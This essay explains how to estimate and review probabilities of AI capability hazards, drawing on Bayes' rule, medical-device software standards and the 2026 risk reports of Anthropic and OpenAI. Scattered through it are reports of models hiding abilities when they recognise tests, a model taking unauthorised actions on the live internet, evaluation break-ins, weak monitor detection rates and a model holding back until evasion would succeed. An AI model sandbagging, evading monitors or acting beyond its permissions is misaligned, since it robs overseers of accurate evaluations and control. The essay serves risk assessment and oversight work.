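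Dilation is a stranger problem, in which new information makes a range wider whatever the information turns out to be. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the chance that some unrelated claim is true is between 0.1 and 0.9. A reliable friend then reports whether "the coin is heads" and the claim are both true or both false, or only one of them is true. Either way, the chance of heads goes from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The wider range is arguably correct, because the report links the coin to a claim the person knows little about, though it seems wrong that they can know in advance that any answer will leave them less certain.

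Uncertainty about how reliable a capability test is can also turn a single likelihood into a range. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, and a model with it fails between 10% and 100% of the time, because it may recognise the test and hide what it can do. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is between 2.4% and 20%. The test is still useful, because no part of this range is above the original 20%.

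A more practical complaint is that honest ranges are too wide to guide action, but how narrow a range needs to be depends on the decision. Downes and Hobbs found expert estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism that were many orders of magnitude apart, and a range that wide would settle very few decisions. The 200-fold range for replication still settles some, because under every rule a complete safeguard is worth buying if it costs less than 0.02 and not worth buying if it costs more than 4. A worse problem is that an assessor can widen a range just to avoid being wrong, which is one more reason to demand an argument for each bound.

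The main alternative to a range is a probability distribution over the possible probabilities. The assessor judges which values within the bounds are more plausible, and the distribution's average gives a single probability. Righetti's 100,000 simulations of epidemic risk work this way. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) uses a related idea to fix risk matrices, deriving warning levels from probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity. People can then check the warnings against what happened, which is valuable for hazards that occur often.

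For the replication hazard, whether the safeguard is worth buying depends on the distribution assumed for the chance of harm, which the evidence doesn't settle. Suppose the chance of emergence averages 0.5. If every value of the chance of harm between 0.001 and 0.05 is equally plausible, its average is 0.0255, the overall probability is 0.013, and the safeguard is worth buying. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally plausible instead, the average is 0.0125, the overall probability is 0.006, and the safeguard isn't worth buying. An assessor who has good evidence for the shape of the distribution should use it. Without such evidence, the assessor should report the bounds and perhaps the averages under two or three shapes.

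### The case against giving numbers

Some critics think numbers make this debate worse. In a Breakthrough Journal essay on AI risk, two longtime critics of environmental predictions of catastrophe are sceptical of p(doom), the popular shorthand for the probability that AI causes a disaster on the scale of human extinction. They want people to examine the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims". They argue that the alarming incidents of 2026 happened in tests designed to find the models' limits, much as test pilots push a prototype to extremes, and that commentators have extrapolated too far from them.

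Much of this criticism supports using ranges. Splitting the hazard into factors and giving a reason for each bound is one way to examine a pathway, and a range makes the imprecision explicit. An assessor can also address the point about tests by counting those incidents only in the upper bound. A stronger position is that nobody should publish any number for such hazards. The usual reply is that decisions imply numbers anyway. A company that declines to spend $1 to prevent a $100 loss is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 0.01, and nobody can challenge that estimate unless the company writes it down.

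That reply shows that a company should examine the number its decision implies, but not that it should publish one. People repeat numbers without their qualifications. They still quote Pearl Buck's "three in a million" more than 60 years later, although Bethe said Compton had made it up. A range is harder to quote carelessly than a single figure, but a journalist can still report only its upper end.

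Sometimes an assessor has no good reason to put any bound on a factor, so its range is 0 to 1. The assessor should then leave the likelihood blank and name the factor that nobody can estimate. The employer can still act, as developers do when they add safeguards because they can't rule out a capability.

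## Rating a hazard as if the capability already existed

An assessor who can't defend any estimate of how likely a capability is to emerge can still rate the hazard by assuming that the capability already exists. In the formula P(harm) = P(E) × d + b, this means setting P(E) to 1, which leaves the added risk d plus the baseline b. The assessor must then calculate d for the whole period, because the capability could cause harm at any point in it. In the earlier example, with an even chance of emergence within three years and a 2% yearly rate of harm afterwards, the added risk rises from 1.6% to 5.8%.

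Rating a hazard as if the capability already existed gives a conditional likelihood, the chance of harm if the capability exists. Entering that figure in a risk matrix without stating the condition overstates the risk. The method also removes only the uncertainty about whether the capability will emerge. It would do little for the replication hazard, where most of the uncertainty is about the harm that would follow.

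### Software that engineers assume will fail

Makers of medical devices have worked this way for two decades. Under IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's 2006 standard for medical-device software, manufacturers had to assume a 100% probability of any software malfunction that could cause a hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, quotes the standard as explaining that nobody agreed on how to determine the probability of software failures by traditional statistical methods.

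The same difficulty arises with ISO 14971, the general standard for managing medical-device risks. The guide to the standard (ISO, 2020) has a separate clause on it, headed "Risks for which probability cannot be estimated". Guidance on applying ISO 14971 to software, published by the British standards body BSI, adds that software doesn't wear out and so doesn't fail at random in use, as a valve might. It recommends evaluating the risks from software faults mostly on the severity of the harm alone.

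The 2015 amendment to IEC 62304, *Medical device software*, gives manufacturers a procedure for sorting software into three safety classes. Software starts in class C, the strictest, according to LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing*. If a failure couldn't contribute to a hazardous situation, the software moves to class A. If it could, the manufacturer assumes the failure will happen and considers only controls outside the software, such as hardware, an independent program or a hospital procedure. If these keep the risk acceptable, the software is also class A. Otherwise it is class B if the worst harm is a minor injury and class C if it is a serious injury or death.

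When a program sets the dose on an infusion pump, a mechanical valve that makes a fatal flow impossible can lower the program's safety class, but more testing of the program cannot. The same rule applied to an AI model would give no credit for the model's own refusals, and some credit for a separate program that checks its answers or a DNA supplier that screens orders. The checking program deserves full credit only if it is independent of the model, which is doubtful if the same company trained both in a similar way.

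The assumption gives a poor estimate of risk. *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology*, by the training company Medical Device HQ, splits the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it leads to harm, much like the split between emergence and harm. Software failure is only one step towards the hazardous situation. Suppose a program displays the wrong drug, a nurse misses the error one time in five, and the drug harms one in ten patients who take it. If the program always fails, 2% of uses end in harm. If it fails once in 100 uses, which the Johner Institute considers achievable for new software that a company has built and tested well, 0.02% do.

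The Institute calls the old rule of assuming a 100% chance of software failure "highly problematic", because it made the risk of almost any standalone program look unacceptable. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions, told the Institute that the committee meant the assumption only for safety classification. The 2015 amendment makes this explicit, so manufacturers can use realistic failure probabilities elsewhere. Similarly, an AI assessor can assume that a capability will emerge when deciding which safeguards a model needs, and estimate the probability of that when reporting how likely the harm is.

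The US Department of Defense rates the degree of control the software has, which the assessor can observe directly, instead of assuming a failure probability. It penalizes skipping the analysis and testing that the rating calls for. The table shows the penalties for a catastrophic hazard, with invented AI examples.

| Software's control | AI example | Risk recorded if the required work is incomplete |
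|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: no safeguard can step in | An unmonitored agent with administrator rights | High |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in | An agent that a monitor can halt | High |
| Redundant: a person or another system must complete each command, with several independent backups | An agent whose commands need approval | Serious |
| Influential: it informs an operator who doesn't need it to avoid an accident | A chatbot that suggests repairs | Medium |

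The programme manager must then decide, in writing, whether to fund the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of the recorded risk. A lack of knowledge therefore leads to a higher rating, and anyone who wants a lower one has to do the work to justify it. This method suits autonomous replication, because a developer chooses how much access its agents get, but it is of little use for weapons uplift, where a person carries out every physical step and the model may control nothing.

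Any large program almost certainly contains faults. The Johner Institute cites a count of 1.4 critical defects per 1,000 lines in a safety-critical system, which would mean 14 in a program of 10,000 lines. A dangerous capability, however, may be entirely absent from a model, so an AI assessor who sets the probability of emergence to 100% may be much further from the truth than an engineer who assumes a software fault.

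### "Cannot rule out"

AI developers have used a version of this assumption since 2025. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. At the time, the third level, ASL-3, applied to models that had reached a weapons threshold much like the lower one in Anthropic's current policy. When Anthropic first used the level, it explained that ASL-3 also applied to any model it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

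In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some harmless stand-ins for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards after Sonnet 3.7, which was still far enough below the threshold not to need them but showed improvement. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were necessary and expected to need practice running them, which was valuable even if Opus 4 turned out to be harmless.

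The new safeguards included separate models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, at first only for biological weapons. To protect the weights, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave its systems and required two people to authorise access. It acknowledged that the checks would block some legitimate requests and need moderately more computing power, and that testers had already found a few ways round them. It kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

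A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused by the distinction between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that the company treats as if it had. The distinction makes hardly any difference to users, but it matters a great deal to an assessor because the first is a finding about the model and the second is a policy. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices used Opus 4 among other models, found no clear gain over the internet alone. That result makes it less likely that Opus 4 had the capability, but it doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, since Anthropic had to choose before the trial took place.

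OpenAI took a similar approach in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the company's High threshold, it described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, extra security and work with outside experts. The next month it treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra is the most informative, because better evidence arrived quickly. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and started monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it ran as an agent. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development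 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that the evidence on Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face had made better monitoring and containment during training urgent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, 25 days after the first announcement, confirms the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and, in the process, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

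OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but at first gave only a small group of testers its most advanced hacking abilities. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and held back a large training run until 28 August. Some of that delay was a response to Hugging Face, so Astra's rating can't explain the whole delay. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also mistake customers' legitimate activity for misuse, even in work unrelated to security, and that a flagged task stops if it came through OpenAI's programming interface.

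The precaution about Astra lasted less than a month because testers can safely give a model real software to attack and see within hours whether it succeeds. Nobody can run the equivalent test for biological weapons. A developer that treats a model as dangerous in biology may have to keep doing so for years without learning whether it was right, and the burden of that assumption grows the longer it lasts.

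Once an assessor assumes the capability, the rating depends mostly on how well the safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would still have an 83% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also monitors requests and accounts, but the example shows why an assessor should rate safeguards against persistent attackers instead of single requests.

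### Safety margins

A developer that waits until a model reaches a threshold has no time to build safeguards. The usual solution is an early-warning test that raises an alarm at a lower level of ability. The gap between the alarm and the threshold, called the safety margin, has to cover the time needed to build the safeguards, the progress models might make between tests, and any ability the testers failed to draw out.

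For a capability measured in time horizons, the alarm level can be calculated as:

alarm level = H / (g × 2^((L + I)/D))

Suppose the threshold is 160 hours, testers may have underestimated the model by a factor of 2, the safeguards take four months to build, tests are four months apart, and the capability doubles every four months. During the eight months covering the interval between tests and the building of the safeguards, the capability doubles twice, a factor of 4. The alarm therefore has to be at 160 / (2 × 4), or 20 hours. With a doubling time of three months it would be 13 hours, and with seven months it would be 36.

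Claude Mythos Preview had already passed the lowest of the three alarms by March 2026, and the other two are in the range that METR can't measure reliably. An early-warning test works only if the alarm falls where the test can still tell models apart, so the assessor may need a different test for the same hazard. Wide margins also cause more false alarms, because an alarm set at an eighth of the threshold would go off even if progress then stopped for good.

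Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and safeguards that people get around. If a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it must act before it proceeds.

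The Code also has a recital, or introductory statement, on the precautionary principle, the idea that incomplete evidence is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger. The recital concerns risks for which scientific data are too poor or too scarce for a complete assessment. The drafters conclude that companies should therefore extrapolate the current trajectories of AI research, development and adoption when they identify systemic risks. A company's list can thus include a hazard that depends on a capability no model has shown. But the recital is about which hazards to consider, and it doesn't set the chance that the capability will emerge to 100%. Signatories still have to estimate the probability and severity of each risk on the list, though they may do it in words such as "unlikely".

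### How the assumption changes a ranking

Suppose an assessor compares two hazards with no baseline risk. Hazard A depends on a capability that would be very dangerous but will probably not appear in the period. Hazard B depends on a less dangerous capability that almost certainly will appear.

| | Chance of emergence | Chance of harm afterwards | Full probability | Probability if emergence is assumed |
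|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Hazard B | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

When the estimate includes the chance that the capability never emerges, hazard B is more than three times as likely as hazard A. If the assessor assumes the capability already exists, A is five times as likely as B. On the Department of Defense's scale, this assumption moves A up two levels, from "occasional" to "frequent", while B stays at "probable".

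The ranking reverses because B's capability is 18 times as likely to emerge as A's, while A is only 5 times as likely to cause harm once its capability exists. If B's capability were less than five times as likely to emerge as A's, A would come first either way. Assuming that the capabilities already exist is therefore fairly safe when comparing hazards whose capabilities are about equally close, such as two kinds of hacking, but unsafe for a list that mixes near and distant ones.

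This mistake can lead a company to choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose either harm would cost 100, a complete safeguard against either costs 1, and the company can afford only one safeguard. Safeguarding against A prevents an average loss of 0.5, and safeguarding against B prevents 1.8. A company that assumes the capability already exists chooses the safeguard against A and prevents 1.3 less loss on average.

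Whether assuming emergence changes the decision also depends on what the safeguard costs. A's safeguard is worth buying when the chance of emergence is above c / (0.1 × 100), where c is its cost. If it costs 0.2, the break-even chance is 2%, and an assessor who is confident that the real chance is higher can assume emergence and reach the same decision as a careful estimate would. If it costs 1, the break-even chance is 10%, and assuming emergence leads the company to waste its money. The two methods lead to different decisions for A whenever the safeguard costs between 0.5 and 10, but for B only when it costs between 1.8 and 2.

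### Objections and replies

The obvious objection to this method is that it makes every imaginable capability a priority. If a model could talk any head of state into launching nuclear weapons, the harm would be enormous and quite likely, so this hazard would rank near the top of any list that assumes the capability exists. An assessor could fill the list with such inventions and push real hazards to the bottom.

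In practice, developers assume a capability only when a model's results come close to the threshold. Anthropic assumed it for Claude Opus 4 but judged that Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, did not approach the threshold. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High when it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Nobody has test results that suggest a model is close to controlling heads of state, so developers do not assume that capability.

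This reply depends on tests that can show when a model is not close to having the capability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. If no test can show that a model is below a threshold, "cannot rule out" will apply to every new model. Developers would then have to apply their strictest safeguards to everything or relax the rule, and commercial pressure favours relaxing it.

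Another objection is that the assumption hides differences in timing. Suppose two capabilities would each cause harm at a rate of 2% a year once they exist. One will appear in a year and the other in nine years. Over a ten-year period, the first adds a risk of 16.5% and the second 2.0%, but an assessor who assumes that both already exist would put each at 18%. The usual reply is that the conditional rating is for choosing safeguards, and a separate forecast tells the company when to start building them. If there is a 10% chance that the capability appears within 18 months and the safeguard takes a year to build, a company that will accept a 10% chance of being late has to start within six months. This is a good answer as long as somebody makes the forecast, which still requires estimating when the capability will appear.

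Assuming that a capability already exists also hides the benefit of preventing it. A developer could remove virology papers from a model's training data, and a government could delay the training of larger models. Either measure might greatly reduce the likelihood of harm, but neither would change a rating that assumes the capability exists. A developer can avoid this problem by showing that its model is far below the capability threshold, but a government rating the whole industry cannot. The government should therefore estimate how likely the capability is to emerge whenever it considers such policies.

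### Choosing between the two approaches

Assuming the capability already exists works best when a developer is choosing safeguards for a particular model, the model's scores are near the threshold, and the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm. It also works well when a mistake would be hard to reverse. A company about to publish a model's weights cannot withdraw them if someone later finds a dangerous ability, so it has more reason to make this assumption than a company that can add safeguards to its own service overnight.

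Estimating the chance that a capability will emerge is better than assuming it exists for ranking hazards that compete for the same budget, for checking a risk against a numerical limit, and for any period long enough that the capability's arrival date matters. The company with hazards A and B could use both approaches. It would first assume emergence to see which harms would be serious enough to need a plan, then rank the plans by full probability before paying for them. The risk matrix would list hazard A as "occasional (0.5%); frequent (10%) if the capability exists", so anyone who learned that the capability had appeared would know which rating to use.

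## Revising the rating and reviewing someone else's

Assessors often have to decide how far to lower an estimate after testers report that a new model failed a test. They seldom get clear evidence that a capability has appeared.

### What a failed test is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. A test detects the capability in 70% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of models that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the capability, and the test would miss it in 30 of them. The other 900 would lack it, and 855 of those would test negative. So 30 of the 885 models that test negative have the capability, and a negative result lowers the estimate from 10% to 3.4%.

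Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. If p is the estimate before the test, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

P(capability | failed test) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

| Detection rate | Estimate after a failure | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 70% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 40% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

The detection rate matters most when the model fails the test. If the rate drops from 95% to 40%, the chance that a model that fails has the dangerous capability rises elevenfold, while the estimate after a pass changes by less than a third. In the last row, models with and without the capability pass equally often, so the assessor learns nothing from either result.

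Testers can measure the false-alarm rate by running the test on models too weak to have the capability. They can't measure the detection rate directly, because no model is known to have the capability. The nearest substitute is to train a model to have and hide a harmless stand-in ability, then see whether the test brings it out.

Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests both lower the detection rate. Suppose a test detects the capability 95% of the time when the testers use the right prompts and tools and the model does its best. If the testers have a 60% chance of finding those prompts and tools, and there is a 30% chance that a capable model recognises the test and holds back, the detection rate is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 40%. If the model then fails the test, the estimate falls only to 6.6%. Repeating the test helps little, because a model that recognises it once will probably do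 so again. If 30% of capable models always hide the ability, no number of repetitions can bring the estimate below about 3%. Testing by a different team with different methods would help more.

A failed test is also much stronger evidence about today's models than about next year's. Suppose the capability, if absent now, has a 40% chance of emerging within three years. Before the test, the chance that it exists by the end of that period is 46%. After a failure on the 70% test it is 42%, and even the 95% test lowers it only to 40%. Assessor A, who was rating today's models, should therefore lower the estimate a good deal, while Assessor B, who was rating the next three years, should hardly change theirs unless the model scored so far below the threshold that the 40% looks too high.

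### Events that should reopen a rating

Some events should make an assessor go back to a rating whatever its review date. Each affects a different part of the estimate.

| Event | What it changes | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a precursor | Chance of emergence | Raise it, but only slightly if most harmless models reach the precursor too |
| The best models saturate a test | Detection rate | Stop counting new results from that test as reassurance, and replace it |
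| Developers adopt a new training method | The trend and the warning time | Refit the forecast, and check that old alarms still work |
| An incident occurs | Rate of unauthorised acts, or strength of defences | Find the cause before deciding how far to raise the rate |
| Someone publishes an open-weight model with the capability | Access | Give no credit for the developers' refusals and monitoring |
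| A safeguard turns out not to have worked | Access, including in the past | Correct earlier ratings as well as the current one |

The cause of an incident matters because it determines whether a repair will prevent the next one. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July all happened in misconfigured evaluations, a mistake that need not recur. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an incident that the AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so fixing a misconfiguration would not have prevented the incident. An assessor who had lowered the expected rate of incidents because the July mistake could be fixed should raise it again.

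A rating also needs an expiry date. Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months, and in that time an ability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.8. Evidence also ages before publication. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage (2025) used evidence up to 20 August 2025, and METR's outside review is dated 28 October, almost ten weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic partly addressed this problem by limiting which later models the pilot covered. A model outside those limits needs a new assessment even if the rating has not expired.

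New evidence should be able to lower a rating as well as raise it. In the first example, the model has an 88.5% chance of failing the test, which would lower the estimate to 3.4%, and an 11.5% chance of passing, which would raise it to 61%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, equals the original 10%. An assessor who expects the next test to raise the estimate on average should therefore raise it now.

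### Anthropic's report of February 2026

Anthropic publishes the fullest ratings of this kind. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) gives each of four hazards a verbal rating that takes the company's safeguards into account. The company rated the risk from sabotage by its own models, and from known chemical and biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

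The sabotage rating rests on several claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic argues that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, that its alignment tests found none, that the model could not have undermined those tests, and that the model has little ability to reason in secret or carry out long tasks unaided. Anthropic then considers eight pathways to disaster, including a model copying itself out of the company and operating on its own.

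In a review dated 12 March, METR agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in the rating because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is stronger for some pathways than for others. A model that attacked outside companies would probably be noticed within weeks, but one that quietly spoiled the results of safety research might not be.

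The argument about automated research was weaker. Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated one of Anthropic's two internal test suites. It scored 0.613 on the other, where a score below 0.6 would have let the company rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Neither suite was reassuring any longer. Anthropic also reported, with low confidence, that the pace of progress had been steady. Much of the remaining support came from a survey of 16 technical staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

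METR reviewed this part of the report too and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the rating. It criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The survey asked whether replacement was more than 50% likely, so the result would have been the same unanimous no if all 16 had put the chance at 40%. Even if the answers are taken at face value, 16 out of 16 saying no is compatible with up to 17% of similar staff saying yes. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR's most important criticism was that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automated all of it.

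METR nevertheless accepted the rating because of other evidence available by then, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field of research. It thought the conclusion was right but the argument for it was inadequate, and a reviewer can consistently hold both views. Anthropic appears to have responded by revising the text. METR expected the public version to change and wrote an updated review to cover the changes.

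Outside reviewers also need access to unpublished material. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers could use what they had received for the earlier sabotage review: five passages cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Why "very low" became "low"

In its next report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering events up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (the successor to the sabotage category) to "low". According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, the company now defines the risk as the total expected harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It splits misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that appear in most situations, and unknown problems that appear only in particular ones. For each, it considers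 the chance that the problem exists, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would miss.

Eight claims support the rating. The most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false, so a reviewer can't treat the eight as independent layers of protection. Suppose two safeguards each have a 5% chance of failing. If they fail independently, both fail 0.25% of the time. If covert capabilities would defeat both, and there is a 4% chance that a model has them, both fail at least 4% of the time.

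Two of thezvi's objections show what a reviewer should look for. Anthropic argues that harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. But misalignment that is still unknown has already got past the company's checks, so the chance of catching it is lower than for misalignment in general. Anthropic also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be lower than the risk from one source, so that rating alone rules out "very low" for the total.

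Anthropic raised the rating because it was less certain, according to a news report on the trading platform Webull, though it thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low". A later Anthropic system card, a document published with a new model, attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". Ord and colleagues recommend making this kind of allowance for model error. Suppose an argument implies a 0.1% chance of harm, but the chance would be 10% if the argument were wrong. If the probability that the argument is wrong rises from 1% to 10%, the total chance of harm rises from about 0.2% to about 1.1%, which moves it from "occasional" to "probable" on the Department of Defense's scale.

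The incidents were also evidence about Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. According to thezvi, its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and the company found the three break-ins among them only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Because it initially missed all three, its detection rate for such events was below 63% at 95% confidence. Ordinary internal use gets closer monitoring than those evaluations did, but the figure is a reason to give less weight to any argument that relies on nobody having seen misbehaviour.

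Better monitoring involves a trade-off between the two rates in Bayes' rule, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Anthropic passes its monitors' alerts through a second filter before people review them. This cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the real detections. That may be a sensible use of reviewers' time if the company counts the lost detections when it calculates how much evidence a month without alerts provides.

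Saturated tests were a bigger problem in August than in February. Anthropic responded partly with a harder test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic's unreleased internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic left out problems that model solved reliably. Still, with a top score of 63%, CoBench can measure progress that the older tests no longer could.

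Anthropic also warns that the relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. thezvi argues that a model clever enough to see that a forbidden strategy would probably fail has reason not to try it, and might start only when it could succeed. Its behaviour would then change long after the capability appeared. If this is right, good behaviour by weaker models is poor evidence of how a stronger one will act, and the assessor should re-estimate inclination after each large jump in ability.

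Anthropic also corrected an older rating. It had believed that filters were stopping its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the public, so the actual risk may have risen very little. But the February rating had given credit for a safeguard that was partly missing, and Anthropic later changed it from "very low" to "low".

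### Words that drift, and ratings that don't compare

Nobody can say exactly how large these changes were, because Anthropic did not attach numbers to the words. In the February report, it calls the risk from automated research "low" in one passage and "very low" in another. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the August rating for that hazard as staying at "low", although February's summary table has "very low". In June, Anthropic (2026) had to correct a system card whose summary rated the alignment risk "low" while the detailed section rated it "very low". Authors and readers would have been more likely to notice these inconsistencies if the words had stood for numerical bands.

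OpenAI, by contrast, publishes ratings of a model's capability, which its Preparedness Framework places at High or Critical. Testers can check such a rating, as they did when they confirmed Critical for Astra within a month, but it does not give the chance of harm. Anthropic's words do refer to that chance, though vaguely. The two companies also focus on different hazards. OpenAI's ratings are best documented for hacking, which Anthropic's report does not treat as one of its main hazards. A government therefore couldn't tell which company's models were riskier by comparing the two.

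Anthropic considers both the risk its models add to the risk from other companies' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Other developers should do the same. If three companies offer equally dangerous models, only the second figure shows the danger, because each company can truthfully claim to add almost nothing when an attacker could use either of the other two models.

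### A reviewer's list of faults

| Fault | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No period stated | The rating would read the same for a month or a decade | Start and end dates, and the models covered |
| No baseline | The assessor describes AI-assisted attacks but not how often such attacks happen anyway | The chance of the same harm without the capability |
| Absence of evidence read as a low probability | "We have seen no sign" appears without an estimate of how likely a sign would have been | A detection rate, and the reason for it |
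| A single category | One word covers factors that are uncertain by a factor of ten or more | A range for each factor |
| Missing pathways | Every listed pathway has an argument, and "any other cause" has none | A list drawn up by someone who hasn't seen the first |
| Unchanged ratings after new evidence | The date and the model change, but the word and the reasons for it stay the same | The reason that the new evidence made no difference |

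Missing pathways are the hardest fault to detect, because a reviewer who reads the assessor's list tends to think along the same lines. If the reviewer writes a list before seeing the assessor's, comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how many pathways both have missed. Suppose the assessor lists eight pathways and the reviewer six, with four in common. The reviewer found half of the assessor's pathways, so the reviewer's six are probably about half of all that exist, or about twelve in total. Together they listed ten, so about two are missing. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many bugs an inspection has missed. For hazard pathways the estimate is usually too low, because both people tend to find the same obvious pathways and miss the same obscure ones.

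An unchanged rating can be correct. Anthropic still rated the alignment risk as "very low" in June, after releasing Claude Mythos Preview, which thezvi considers several releases' worth of improvement over Opus 4.6. The company had at least reconsidered the risk. It had issued an update on the risk from Mythos Preview, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 discusses how Opus 4.8 changes the latest risk report's analysis. A reviewer can also ask which test result or incident would have raised the rating. If the assessor can't name one, the rating didn't depend on the evidence.
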